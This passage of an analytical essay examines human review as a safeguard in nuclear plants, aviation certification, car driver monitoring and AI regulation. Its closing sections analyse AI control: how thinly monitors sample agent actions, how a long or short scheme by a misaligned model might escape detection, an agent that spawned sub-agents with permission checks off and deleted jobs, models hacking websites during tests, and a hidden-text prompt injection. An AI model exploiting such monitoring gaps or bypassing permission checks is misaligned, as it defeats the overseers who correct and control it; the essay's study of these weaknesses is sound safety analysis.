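| High | 1/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

An independent checker catches 99% of the worker's errors, while a highly dependent one catches only about half. Making the dependent checker more careful barely helps. If that checker's own miss rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the chance of missing the worker's error would fall only from 50.5% to 50.05%. Adding a third checker who relied just as heavily on the second would still leave about a 1 in 390 chance of an uncaught error. An employer would gain far more by making the checkers independent, for instance by hiding the first result from the second person or having them use a different instrument.

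The values of $d$ are much less well supported than the arithmetic. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for four decades. In their own preliminary data, from student operators on a simplified simulator, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate depends on one or two students who failed both actions. The same student performed both actions in a pair, so the results provide little evidence about a second person checking the first.

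### Fourteen crews in Norway

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compares predictions with the performance of 14 crews of licensed operators, all from one plant, at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used THERP and other methods to produce 14 sets of predictions for 15 possible failures. The teams did not know how the crews had performed, and the staff who scored the crews had not seen the predictions.

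Each crew faced two kinds of emergency, each in a plain and a complicated version. In one, a tube broke inside a steam generator and let radioactive reactor water leak into the steam side of the plant. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply, and the crew had to start backup cooling for the reactor before the generators boiled dry. Because of simulator problems, only ten crews produced usable results for the second kind.

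| Task | Complication | Crews that missed the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the broken steam generator | None | 1 of 14 |
| The same | A broken steam pipe and no radiation readings | 7 of 14 |
| Shut off a leaking relief valve | Indicator showed "open" | 0 of 7 |
| The same | Indicator showed "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Start backup cooling | None | 0 of 10 |
| The same | Two of three level gauges wrong, and a weak pump to distract the crew | 7 of 10 |

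The relief valve test closely resembled Three Mile Island, where the valve's light went out although the valve was open. According to a draft report circulated by the staff director of the NRC's inquiry into that accident (Cornell, 1979), the original control room had no such light. The plant installed it after the valve failed open a year before the accident. In the simulator, crews had only five minutes to shut off the leak, and clearer signs of it would have appeared later. The seven failures therefore show that the crews trusted the indicator at first, but not that they would never have found the leak.

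One team, using a simplified version of THERP, had estimated a 2.5% chance that a crew would fail when given the misleading indicator. If that were right, the chance of all seven crews failing would have been about six in a trillion. The team had assumed that crews would need no further diagnosis once they were in the correct emergency procedure. Many other teams were also too optimistic about the hardest tasks.

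The teams also disagreed widely with each other. Even after the NRC study excluded the highest and lowest estimates for each event, the rest differed by up to 100-fold for the broken tube and by about tenfold for the loss of water. No method gave estimates that were consistently too high or too low, so an analyst cannot pick a supposedly cautious method and treat its answer as an upper limit.

Most teams were too pessimistic about dependence. They had used THERP's formulas to predict how often a crew that missed the first deadline for starting backup cooling would also miss the second, 25 minutes later. Seven crews missed the first deadline, and all of them met the second, one with a minute to spare. Once the steam generators were dry, the level readings became flat lines, which made it easier to see that the gauges were wrong. New evidence between two attempts by the same people makes the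 attempts less dependent, but THERP's usual questions about shared crew, location and procedure can overlook it.

Of the three crews that started backup cooling in time despite the false gauges, only one had worked out that the gauges were wrong, and it had extra time because it was slow at an earlier step. The other two had unintentionally raised the reactor's pressure, which was another signal to start the cooling. The number of successes therefore overstates how many crews made the diagnosis that the safety analysis needed.

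Conditions at Halden may have made the crews look worse than they would have at their own plant. Each crew had three people, fewer than the plant would have in such an emergency, and used computer screens instead of their usual panels. Some of the time limits came from trainers' expectations, so a crew could miss one of those limits without endangering the reactor.

The number of crews matters even more. If none of 14 crews fails, the 90% range for the true failure probability still runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 13%. The study could therefore show that an estimate for a hard task was far too optimistic, but for an easy task it could not confirm an estimate as low as safety arguments often need.

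### The same method in different hands

In the Norwegian study, nearly every team used a different method, so it was hard to tell whether the method or the analyst caused an error. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) had nine teams apply four methods, with at least two teams on each. The teams predicted how four crews would perform in three scenarios at a US plant's training simulator. Unlike the teams in the Norwegian study, they could visit the plant, watch a crew train and interview the trainers.

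Teams using the same method mostly produced estimates within a factor of ten of each other, which was better than many people expected. But they often reached similar numbers for different reasons. One team might expect a crew to misdiagnose the problem, while another expected it to make a slip when carrying out the right action. A plant would respond to the first prediction with better displays or training in diagnosis, and to the second with better controls. Agreement on the total is therefore not very helpful if the analysts disagree about what needs fixing. After their interviews, two teams held opposite views on whether the crews' experience would help them with the most difficult diagnosis.

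In one scenario, a steam generator tube broke while the crew was already dealing with a loss of water. The water they were pumping into that steam generator hid the leak at first. Three of the four crews missed the 40-minute limit for isolating the leak and controlling the pressure, and several of the teams predicting crew performance had underestimated the difficulty. Yet two of the late crews still kept the steam generator's relief valve from opening, which was the purpose of the limit. The failure rate was 75% if failure meant missing the limit but 25% if it meant letting the valve open, so a predicted probability means little until the analyst has defined failure.

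In the same scenario, a pump showed full flow although none of its water was reaching the steam generators, and all four crews realised that something was wrong. This success would have been hard to predict from general error rates. The crews' plant had previously found valves in the wrong position and had trained them on similar situations, which Forester and colleagues think may have helped.

### Whether a rough number is better than none

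The evidence is mixed on whether these numbers correctly show which human actions are the most likely to fail. The usual defence of them is that an analyst mainly needs this ranking, not exact probabilities. For the broken tube, the Norwegian study's combined predictions put the four hardest tasks in the right order but did not clearly separate the easier ones. For the loss of water, they wrongly ranked the second chance to start backup cooling as harder than the first. Individual teams often got the order wrong, and some gave hard and easy tasks probabilities less than tenfold apart.

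Pooling several teams' estimates might therefore produce a useful ranking, but a plant normally relies on one team. Critics have the stronger case when a single estimate decides whether a design is acceptable. A figure such as 2.5% looks like a measurement, and readers can't tell from it that another competent team might have estimated 25%.

An aviation analyst who gives pilots full credit without stating a number is still guessing, because full credit amounts to a failure probability of zero, which is more optimistic than anything in THERP. A written estimate at least lets a reviewer recalculate the risk with a probability ten or a hundred times higher. The uncertainty matters little if the design still meets its target. Otherwise, the plant needs evidence from crews or a design that depends on them less.

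The analysis behind an error probability can also be more useful than the probability itself. In the Norwegian study, analysts whose methods required them to describe how a crew might go wrong often predicted what the crews actually did. Their probabilities were no more accurate, but a designer can act on a description of a misleading gauge without knowing exactly how often it will mislead someone. Similarly, a second purpose of the THERP handbook was to help its users recognise equipment and procedures that make mistakes more likely.

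### What a nuclear plant has to show

Hanauer (1982), who worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explained in *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that reviewers at the time judged a plant's human factors by looking directly at its training, procedures and displays. They did not compare calculated error probabilities with a limit, though Hanauer thought that judging plants by such numbers was an ideal that might become possible later.

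When a plant's safety analysis relies on human action, for example when operators are the backup for a digital protection system, the NRC now asks the plant to compare the time available with the time needed. The time available depends on the physics of the accident and ends when the action can no longer prevent the harm. The time needed covers noticing the problem, diagnosing it and acting. The plant has to show that the time available is longer than the time needed, and then confirm this with crews in a simulator.

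The comparison is reliable only if timing starts at the right event. In the American scenario with the hidden leak, the 40 minutes began when the tube broke, but the crews could not see clear signs of the break until later. Even the fastest crew barely met the limit. An analyst who timed crews from the first clear sign would have left out this delay and wrongly found a comfortable margin.

For a new control room, NRC guidance also calls for integrated system validation, a test of the whole room with its displays, alarms, procedures and staff working together. The participants should be operators like those who will run the plant, not the people who designed it, and the scenarios should include failed instruments. The test can reveal problems that separate checks miss, such as an alarm that works but goes unnoticed among a hundred others. Like the Norwegian study, though, a test with only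 a few crews cannot prove that failures are rare.

Of these requirements, whole-room validation has the clearer link to Three Mile Island. After the accident, the NRC adopted a rule that control room designs must reflect current human factors principles, and its validation guidance, first issued in the 1990s, builds on that rule. Engineers were already drafting a US standard on operator response times in the 1970s, so the comparison of times did not begin with the accident. The American Nuclear Society published that standard in 1984.

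The most direct legacy is a requirement that control rooms show whether relief valves are actually open. The Norwegian results strongly support it, since every crew with a correct indicator shut off the leak in time and no crew with a false one did. They also show its limit, because the simulated valve had stuck only slightly open and its position indicator could still read "closed". So operators still need to check the indicator against other signs of a leak, such as the pressure in the tank that collects the escaping steam.

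## What aircraft and car regulators now accept as proof

US nuclear plants have to confirm in a simulator that their operators can act in time. Airliner manufacturers have had more freedom to rely on judgement, and the FAA knew this was a weakness long before the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA's *Commercial Airplane Certification Process Study* (2002), conducted with industry, NASA and other government bodies, reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular system, and called the available qualitative methods "not very satisfactory". It also found no reliable process for checking that the assumptions in a safety assessment matched the way airlines flew and maintained their aircraft.

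The study supported this with accidents that followed failure conditions graded minor or major, which are not supposed to destroy an aircraft. Analysts gave one of those grades to the loss of a single attitude display, the instrument that shows whether the aircraft is banking or climbing. In December 1999 a Korean Air Lines 747 took off from Stansted, near London, with a faulty attitude display on the captain's side. A buzzer sounded at least 14 times to warn that the instruments disagreed, and the flight engineer twice called out "bank", but the aircraft rolled to 90 degrees and crashed 55 seconds after take-off. On the previous flight, a different captain had noticed the fault, handed control to the first officer and switched to another data source.

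The study accepted that crews cope with single failures in the vast majority of cases, and a handful of crashes can't show how often crews fail to cope. But the study identified the problem a decade before Boeing first tested MCAS hazards in a simulator.

### What the reviews of 2019 asked for

After the 737 MAX crashes, a joint review by aviation authorities looked at where the pilot reaction times that manufacturers assume came from. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023), by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, summarises the findings. FAA flight-test guidance allows at least one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and another one to three seconds before the recovery starts. Manufacturers seem to have turned this into a design assumption that airline pilots will respond correctly within four seconds.

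The reviewers found no studies that supported these times. In FAA experiments, private pilots sometimes took minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. A NASA study found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event. Yet manufacturers had to justify an assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

The NTSB (2019) sent the FAA seven recommendations in September. The table lists each one with later related events. A related event does not mean that the FAA adopted the recommendation or that the NTSB was satisfied.

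| Recommendation | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do | Related events since |
|---|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reconsider its MAX assessments with all possible alerts included, and improve the design, procedures or training where needed | An independent board reviewed the MCAS redesign in 2020, and the MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners | A 2020 law set conditions for new and amended designs, but the recommendation also covers existing ones |
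| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to check their own processes | EASA, the European regulator, proposed its own method for checking assumptions |
| A-19-13 | Develop robust methods for validating assumptions about pilots | GAMA found in 2023 that guidance on this was still missing, then published methods of its own |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into the rules, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits | The FAA issued a new safety assessment rule and circular in 2024 |
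| A-19-15 | Develop design standards for tools that make failure indications clearer and put them in order of priority | GAMA had asked for clearer guidelines on alerts in 2020, partly to avoid design changes it considered unnecessary |
| A-19-16 | Require such tools on airliners | New alerting requirements for the 737 take effect in 2027 and 2029 |

The 2024 circular partly addresses recommendation A-19-14 by including questions about a crew that does nothing or acts late, but it still treats crew error as impossible to quantify.

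### The 2020 law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, with several provisions that respond directly to the MCAS accidents. The Act requires the FAA to write rules under which a company changing an existing airliner must assess every significant change, using realistic pilot response times and considering the effect on the whole aircraft. The company must also give FAA staff the data and assumptions behind the assessment, and update it after each later significant change. Boeing had not updated its stabilizer assessment after expanding MCAS in 2016.

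Another provision bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended design for airliners with 30 or more passenger seats, and for some cargo aircraft, unless the applicant has shown that it used realistic assumptions about response times. Those assumptions must rest on "test data, analysis, or other technical validation methods" and take account of the scientific consensus.

This condition is weaker than it appears. It takes effect only after the FAA issues rules based on an expert review of pilot-response assumptions, and the Act lets the FAA decide which rules are necessary. Analysis can satisfy it in place of tests. It also covers only how quickly pilots respond, whereas the Lion Air crews reacted quickly but struggled to work out what was wrong.

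The Act also requires manufacturers to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience in operational evaluations. The FAA changed its process accordingly in late 2021, according to its *Certification Reform Efforts* page. These evaluations help determine how much training pilots need, so a manufacturer could meet this requirement and still rely on its own test pilots when it grades a failure.

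### European guidance and industry methods

EASA addressed the grading more directly in 2022, when it proposed a memorandum on assumptions about crews in functional hazard assessments. FlightGlobal quotes EASA as saying that most applicants "do not conduct any systematic and structured activity" to show that these assumptions are valid. In the proposal, EASA expected at least a documented process and traceable evidence, especially where a lower grade depends on the crew. The proposal also covers how pilots recognise and diagnose a failure and sets criteria for how closely to examine each assumption, according to ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, which reproduces EASA's summary.

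EASA has also issued guidance for aircraft already in service. Its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* (December 2025) lists a final memorandum on using incident reports to find unsafe conditions that originate in human performance. After the incidents before Air France 447, Airbus had concluded that the systems worked as designed. Such guidance gives a manufacturer reason to examine how crews behaved as well.

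GAMA's working group drew 15 recommendations from the reviews of the MAX. It moved some of the proposed work from regulators to industry because it thought voluntary methods would suit that work better. One result is GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), which describes how to identify errors a crew might make, assess their severity and validate the findings.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) ranks airline pilots as the first choice for test crews and development test pilots as the last. It excludes anyone who helped develop the design or the test scenarios. The sample should include some pilots near the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000 hours, if possible from two or three cultural or language backgrounds. Both members of a crew should come from the same airline, so that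 differences in company procedures do not confuse the results.

This advice is sound and would have corrected several weaknesses in Boeing's MCAS tests. But it is optional, and it lets manufacturers weigh representativeness against cost, confidentiality and the availability of pilots. A Boeing employee chairs the working group, and most of its members come from companies that would have to pay for the tests. The group therefore has practical knowledge of certification, but also an interest in keeping the demands modest.

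### What an applicant now does

Taken together, the law, the guidance and the industry methods describe a process like this for a company changing an existing airliner:

1. At the start, it gives the FAA a single document listing every new system and intended change it knows of.
2. It identifies the failure conditions and grades each one by its effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers, using realistic response times.
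3. It records what each grade assumes about the crew, including what they will notice, how they will interpret it, what they will do and how quickly. It also records the training they will need.
4. It decides how much evidence each assumption requires. A critical task, a novel or complex system, or low confidence in the assumption calls for more.
5. It tests the important assumptions with representative crews, both in isolation and together with the other alerts and systems that the failure would affect.
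6. If the crews do not respond as assumed, it changes the design, the procedures, the training or the grade.
7. It repeats the assessment after any later significant change and tells the FAA what has changed.
8. Airline pilots with varying levels of experience take part in the evaluation that sets training requirements.

The 2020 law or the FAA policies that implement it call for the disclosure, the updates and the use of airline pilots in the training evaluation. The tests in the middle of the list depend much more on guidance and voluntary methods, so the strength of the evidence may vary between projects. Regulators also do not always agree on what evidence they want. A joint paper by CATA (2018), a group of certification authorities for large aircraft, noted diverging interpretations of the rule on flight deck design and crew error, although the rule's text was already harmonised.

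### How much three to five crews can show

GAMA recommends testing with three to five crews, in line with European guidance, and that number can include crews from the certification authority. If a share $q$ of all crews would mishandle a failure, the chance that at least one of $n$ test crews does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

| Crews that would mishandle the failure | Chance of seeing it with three crews | With five crews |
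|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 70% | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 27% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 5% |

A small test is quite good at finding a design that confuses a third of all crews, which is its main purpose, but it can't confirm that crews almost always succeed. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one crew in 100 would fail, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 crews without a single failure. Given how often its sensors failed, the MCAS design could have tolerated a crew failure rate of roughly one in 100 at most.

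The training that test crews receive also limits what a test can show. GAMA advises manufacturers to train participants well enough to rule out lack of training as an explanation for any problem, which makes it easier to trace problems to the display or the procedure. It also sensibly warns against emphasising one failure so much that pilots anticipate it. But airline crews may have trained months earlier, or never practised the failure being tested. A test with freshly trained crews could therefore miss a gap in airline training like the one before Air France 447.

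### The 737 MAX 10

On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the 737 MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX. It was the first commercial aircraft approved under the full requirements of the 2020 law, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026). Boeing tested the aircraft for over 2,000 hours in the air, on almost 1,000 flights, and for another 1,000 hours on the ground.

Those totals are weak evidence of how airline crews will respond to a failure. Flight tests need test pilots on board for safety, and much of the flying measures how the aircraft itself performs. The more relevant evidence would be in Boeing's safety assessments and human factors evaluations, which the 2020 law made more demanding. The approval shows that the FAA was satisfied with them. It will take longer to learn whether the new process catches mistaken assumptions about pilots, because Boeing had not yet delivered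 any of these aircraft.

The MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system, and its approval set deadlines for the rest of the family. From October 2027, any newly certificated 737 must have enhanced angle-of-attack and crew-alerting protections. Airlines must update their existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The changes include a system to handle false angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings.

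These changes give the crew less to cope with, so they are useful even if nobody can measure pilots' error rates accurately. A crew that can turn off a false warning, such as the stick shaker on the Lion Air flights, can think and hear other sounds more easily. But the pilots must still decide correctly that the warning is false, and silencing a real stall warning could be fatal. October 2029 is also more than ten years after the second MAX crash.

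### "Full control" and clear indications

About two weeks before the approval, the FAA judged a different MAX fault. A software problem could make an automated navigation function unavailable during certain procedures after a missed approach, when pilots break off a landing and climb away. Losing it would increase their workload at a critical time. The FAA had delayed certification over this, but an internal review board decided that it was not a safety concern. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that pilots "retain full control of the aircraft" and that the indications are "clear and unambiguous".

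This argument, like the one for MCAS, accepts a fault on the ground that pilots can handle it, but the two faults place quite different demands on the crew. A misfiring MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, so the crew had to identify the cause and stop it before they lost control. In the navigation fault, the pilots lose the automation's help and have to do more of the work themselves. If they react slowly, the aircraft may stray from its intended path, but the fault does not force it into a dive.

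The crew's knowledge also differs. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and when MCAS misfired, the crew also received several alerts that pointed to other problems. For the navigation fault, Boeing has given operators procedures to use until it finishes a permanent software fix, and the FAA planned to send them more information.

The FAA's conclusion is therefore more plausible than Boeing's was, but its two reasons cover only part of the pilots' response. "Full control" means that a pilot can fly the aircraft, and clear indications should help the pilot notice and diagnose the fault. Neither establishes how often a busy crew would overlook the indications, or how far the aircraft might stray before they noticed. The FAA's quoted statement gives the agency's judgement but no test results, and Ryan's report describes no trials with airline crews. In a convincing test, crews would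 fly an unexpected missed approach in a simulator, with normal radio calls and other work, and lose the function without warning. Their deviations from the correct path would show whether the extra workload mattered.

### Cars and the proof that a monitor works

Car rules focus on the driver monitoring system. After investigating the two fatal Ford crashes, the NTSB wrote in March 2026 of an "urgent need" for US performance requirements for these systems. It also criticised the lack of federal guidelines for how manufacturers put partial automation into their cars. NHTSA was still researching how well monitors prevent distraction. An American manufacturer could therefore decide how long a driver may look away and what counts as looking back.

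The NTSB pointed out that the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety already used stricter tests. Both organisations publish ratings, and a poor rating may reduce a manufacturer's sales but does not keep the car off the road. A system with serious gaps can also receive a good rating, as BlueCruise did when two American testers compared it with its rivals.

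In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force in 2024, a Level 2 system needs official approval before sale. The regulation requires the system to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give escalating warnings if the driver isn't. In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, which it calls combined driver assistance. Mandatory rules can set a minimum for every manufacturer, unlike ratings, which mostly reward those that choose to compete on safety.

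Tests can show whether a driver monitor detects a long glance at a screen, a series of short ones or a phone held in front of the windscreen. Such tests would have exposed both gaps in Ford's monitor. But they can't show whether a driver who passes every check will brake for a stopped car. To measure that, a manufacturer would have to stage a hazard for unsuspecting drivers after a long, uneventful drive.

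Regulators can also make safety depend less on the driver's response. The NTSB found that the Ford cars' collision avoidance systems probably could not have handled a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark, but that a recently issued federal safety standard covers such cases. It also objected that Ford let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and did not require the car's speed-limiting system to be active during partial automation. The NTSB concluded that if the Ford in Philadelphia had kept to the speed limit, its systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

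## Human review as a safeguard in AI laws and risk assessments

The UN regulation on partial driving automation requires a car to check that its driver is engaged. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems but sets no standard for how often the overseers must succeed. AI developers and public bodies also rely on human review in their own risk assessments, sometimes with little detail about what the reviewer has to notice.

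### What Article 14 requires

The Act places extra duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use to make decisions about people. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, usually the developer, must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The people overseeing the system must be able to do several things, which match the four parts of a response quite well:

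| Part of the response | What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies and stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it | What share of anomalies they must catch |
| Diagnose | Interpret the output correctly | How often they may get it wrong |
| Choose | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | When they should do so |
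| Act in time | Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar | How much time they will have |

This is more thorough than Boeing's early simulator tests of MCAS, which hardly examined whether pilots could diagnose the fault. But people who are able to intervene may still not do so, as on Lion Air 610, where the crew could have flipped the cutout switches at any time and never did.

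The Act's omission of a detection rate or time limit is partly deliberate, or at least sensible, because the same article covers software that marks exams and software that helps run a power grid, and no single figure would suit both. The Act could still have required each provider to state its own figures and the evidence for them.

Article 14 directs human oversight particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This puts overseers in much the same position as the plant operators Bainbridge described, who had to do the tasks that designers could not automate.

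The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. Separate confirmation matters because a second checker who depends heavily on the first catches only about half of the first one's errors, according to the nuclear method THERP.

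The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. Even if the chart shows who is responsible for noticing a fault, it isn't evidence that this person would notice it.

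### A later start and a draft standard

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

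A draft European standard may fill some of the gaps in the meantime. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by Germany's standards institute, DIN, has clauses on the reaction timeframe, overload and cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. It also divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. A Level 2 driver does the first, a Level 3 driver the second, and an Uber manager checking last week's video the third. These kinds of oversight fail in different ways, so it helps if a provider has to specify which one it means.

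The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The clause is less than a page long, so it probably doesn't prescribe a detailed test. According to DIN, public consultation on the draft ran until 7 October 2026, and the final version may differ.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes a range of compliance tests, from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether the oversight works. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and that its overseers have attended a course, but the training programme at Three Mile Island would also have passed that kind of inspection.

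### Human involvement and the risk class

In aviation, an analyst who expects the crew to cope can give a failure a lower hazard classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would rule out the equivalent step for AI. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. Software that ranks job applicants would stay in the high-risk class even if a recruiter read every application.

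This improves on the way Boeing graded MCAS, but companies may be able to avoid it. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of a 2025 research seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg points out that the oversight duties do not cover systems intended only for a "preparatory task", and asks how to interpret that exception. A company could argue that its software merely prepares a file for a human decision, even if the human almost always follows the software's suggestion.

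### Manual review at Anthropic

Some AI developers publish assessments of the risks from their own models. Anthropic's report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages, and one of its subjects is misalignment, which covers a model behaving in ways that a fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how the company breaks this risk into factors:

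$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{misalignment}) \times \text{harm if it occurs} \times \text{share of harm not mitigated}$$

Human review can reduce only the last factor. It therefore has the same role as the pilot or operator in a fault tree, and assessors likewise need to give it a failure rate.

Anthropic uses AI models to monitor records of how its staff use its systems. A second automated stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers for manual review, according to a security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That number is manageable, because one person reviewing cases for 40 hours a week could spend 48 minutes on each. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, had over 100 alarms in a few minutes. Removing false alarms should also make real problems a larger share of the cases researchers see, and people detect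 common targets more readily than rare ones.

The earlier stages look weaker. The monitors check all the written reasoning from common types of AI agent, but only 25% of the impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and 0.02% of the rest. A reviewer can't catch anything that the monitors never sampled:

$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{sampled}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{sampled}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{flagged}) \times P(\text{recognised} \mid \text{kept})$$

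Suppose the monitor samples 25% of actions and flags 80% of the harmful ones it samples, the filter passes 90% of those to the researchers, and the researchers recognise 95% of what they receive. All these figures except the sampling rate are invented. The whole process would catch about 17% of harmful actions. Perfect researchers would raise that only to 18%, but sampling every action would raise it to 68%. The researchers' miss rate alone would therefore be a poor measure of how well the safeguard works.

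Anthropic has a reply to this. In thezvi's paraphrase, it argues that a model would have to think about causing a catastrophe so often before succeeding that the monitoring would catch it at least once. If the monitors sample each record independently at 0.2%, the chance of sampling at least one of $n$ incriminating records is

$$1-(1-0.002)^n$$

or about 18% for 100 records and 86% for 1,000. So the argument is reasonable for a long scheme that leaves many traces, and poor for a short one. It also assumes that someone would recognise the trace. thezvi doubts this, because dangerous misalignment might look much like the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. That would be a failure of diagnosis, which more sampling does not fix.

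The manual review also happens after the event, so it can interrupt a long plan or prevent a repeat, but it can't stop a single destructive action.

### Failures that never reached a reviewer

One incident in the August report shows how a case can miss every stage. Anthropic was not logging the AI use of an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees.

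In a longer failure, about 50,000 outside workers who rate Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. It lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered some 133 million exchanges. One setting turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged (a common cause failure), so nothing reached the people who review such flags. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding those of authorised testers, the model flagged 62, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. That is fairly reassuring, but only to the extent that the searching model would have recognised misuse.

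By thezvi's account, Anthropic ran safety tests 141,006 times with unintended internet access, and in three incidents a model hacked real websites. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Sampling 0.2% of those runs would have given monitors about 280 to check, so thin sampling may not fully explain why they missed the problem. They may have been looking for misconduct by the model rather than a mistake in the test's set-up.

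Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. According to rud.is, the company thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low". It was sensible to distrust the argument, but the new rating does not show how much of the risk depends on people noticing problems.

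Anthropic's earlier *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, had a similar problem of scope. It described a test in which experts tried to defeat the company's monitoring. Three days later the company corrected the text to say that the experts had tested one key component, not the full system. Readers of the first version could easily have assumed that the result applied to the whole system.

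Anthropic disclosed most of these weaknesses voluntarily, and a company that published less would look better here without being safer. Its reports also aren't evidence of how other developers treat human review.

### "Human review" on a risk register

Public bodies often record their risks in a register, with a column for the measures that reduce each one. Karl Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and investigations, argues that they routinely rely on the phrase "human review" in that column. In Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, he uses three court cases to show how much the phrase can hide, and each fails or nearly fails at a different point:

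- In one, someone hid instructions to AI systems in tiny white text on a white background. A person reading the document would not have noticed anything wrong. The court was not using AI, so the trick had no effect.
- In another, false transcripts carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature. The opposing lawyers diagnosed the problem by getting an independent transcript, which differed in 39 places, and contacting the transcriber.
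- In the third, a Florida lawyer said he had found and removed invented legal authorities from an AI-generated draft. The uncorrected draft went to the court anyway, so the failure came in carrying out the right decision.

These are court filings, not public-sector risk assessments, and they can't show how often registers are this vague. But they show why a register that lists "human review" needs to describe the task. Hopkins also points out that the safeguard can weaken while the register stays the same, for example if an organisation doubles the volume of work or loses its experienced staff.

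Set side by side, the claims rely on the reviewer in different ways:

| Where human review appears | What the reviewer should notice | Time and information | Miss rate | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14, all high-risk systems | Anomalies and unexpected performance | Tools to interpret the output, but no stated time | None | That people able to respond will do so in time |
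| Article 14, biometric matches | A wrong match | A check before anyone acts on the match | None | That the two checkers do not make the same mistake |
| Anthropic, flagged agent activity | Harmful behaviour by a model | About 50 cases a week, after the event | None in rud.is' account | That automated stages have noticed the problem first |
| Anthropic, access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Presumably, an unjustified request | A second person must approve, with no further detail in rud.is' account | None in rud.is' account | That a colleague will question the request and refuse it |
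| A register entry that reads only "human review" | Not stated | Not stated | None | All four parts |

The third row may be the most misleading, although the bottom row is the easiest to criticise. The reviewers in the third row are experts with a reasonable workload, so a reader could overlook how little reaches them.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that only rubber-stamp a decision. They want developers to build the safety case from risk management throughout development. A developer would then have to ask early which failures a reviewer must catch, while it could still change the system to make those failures visible.

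### Legitimacy and blame

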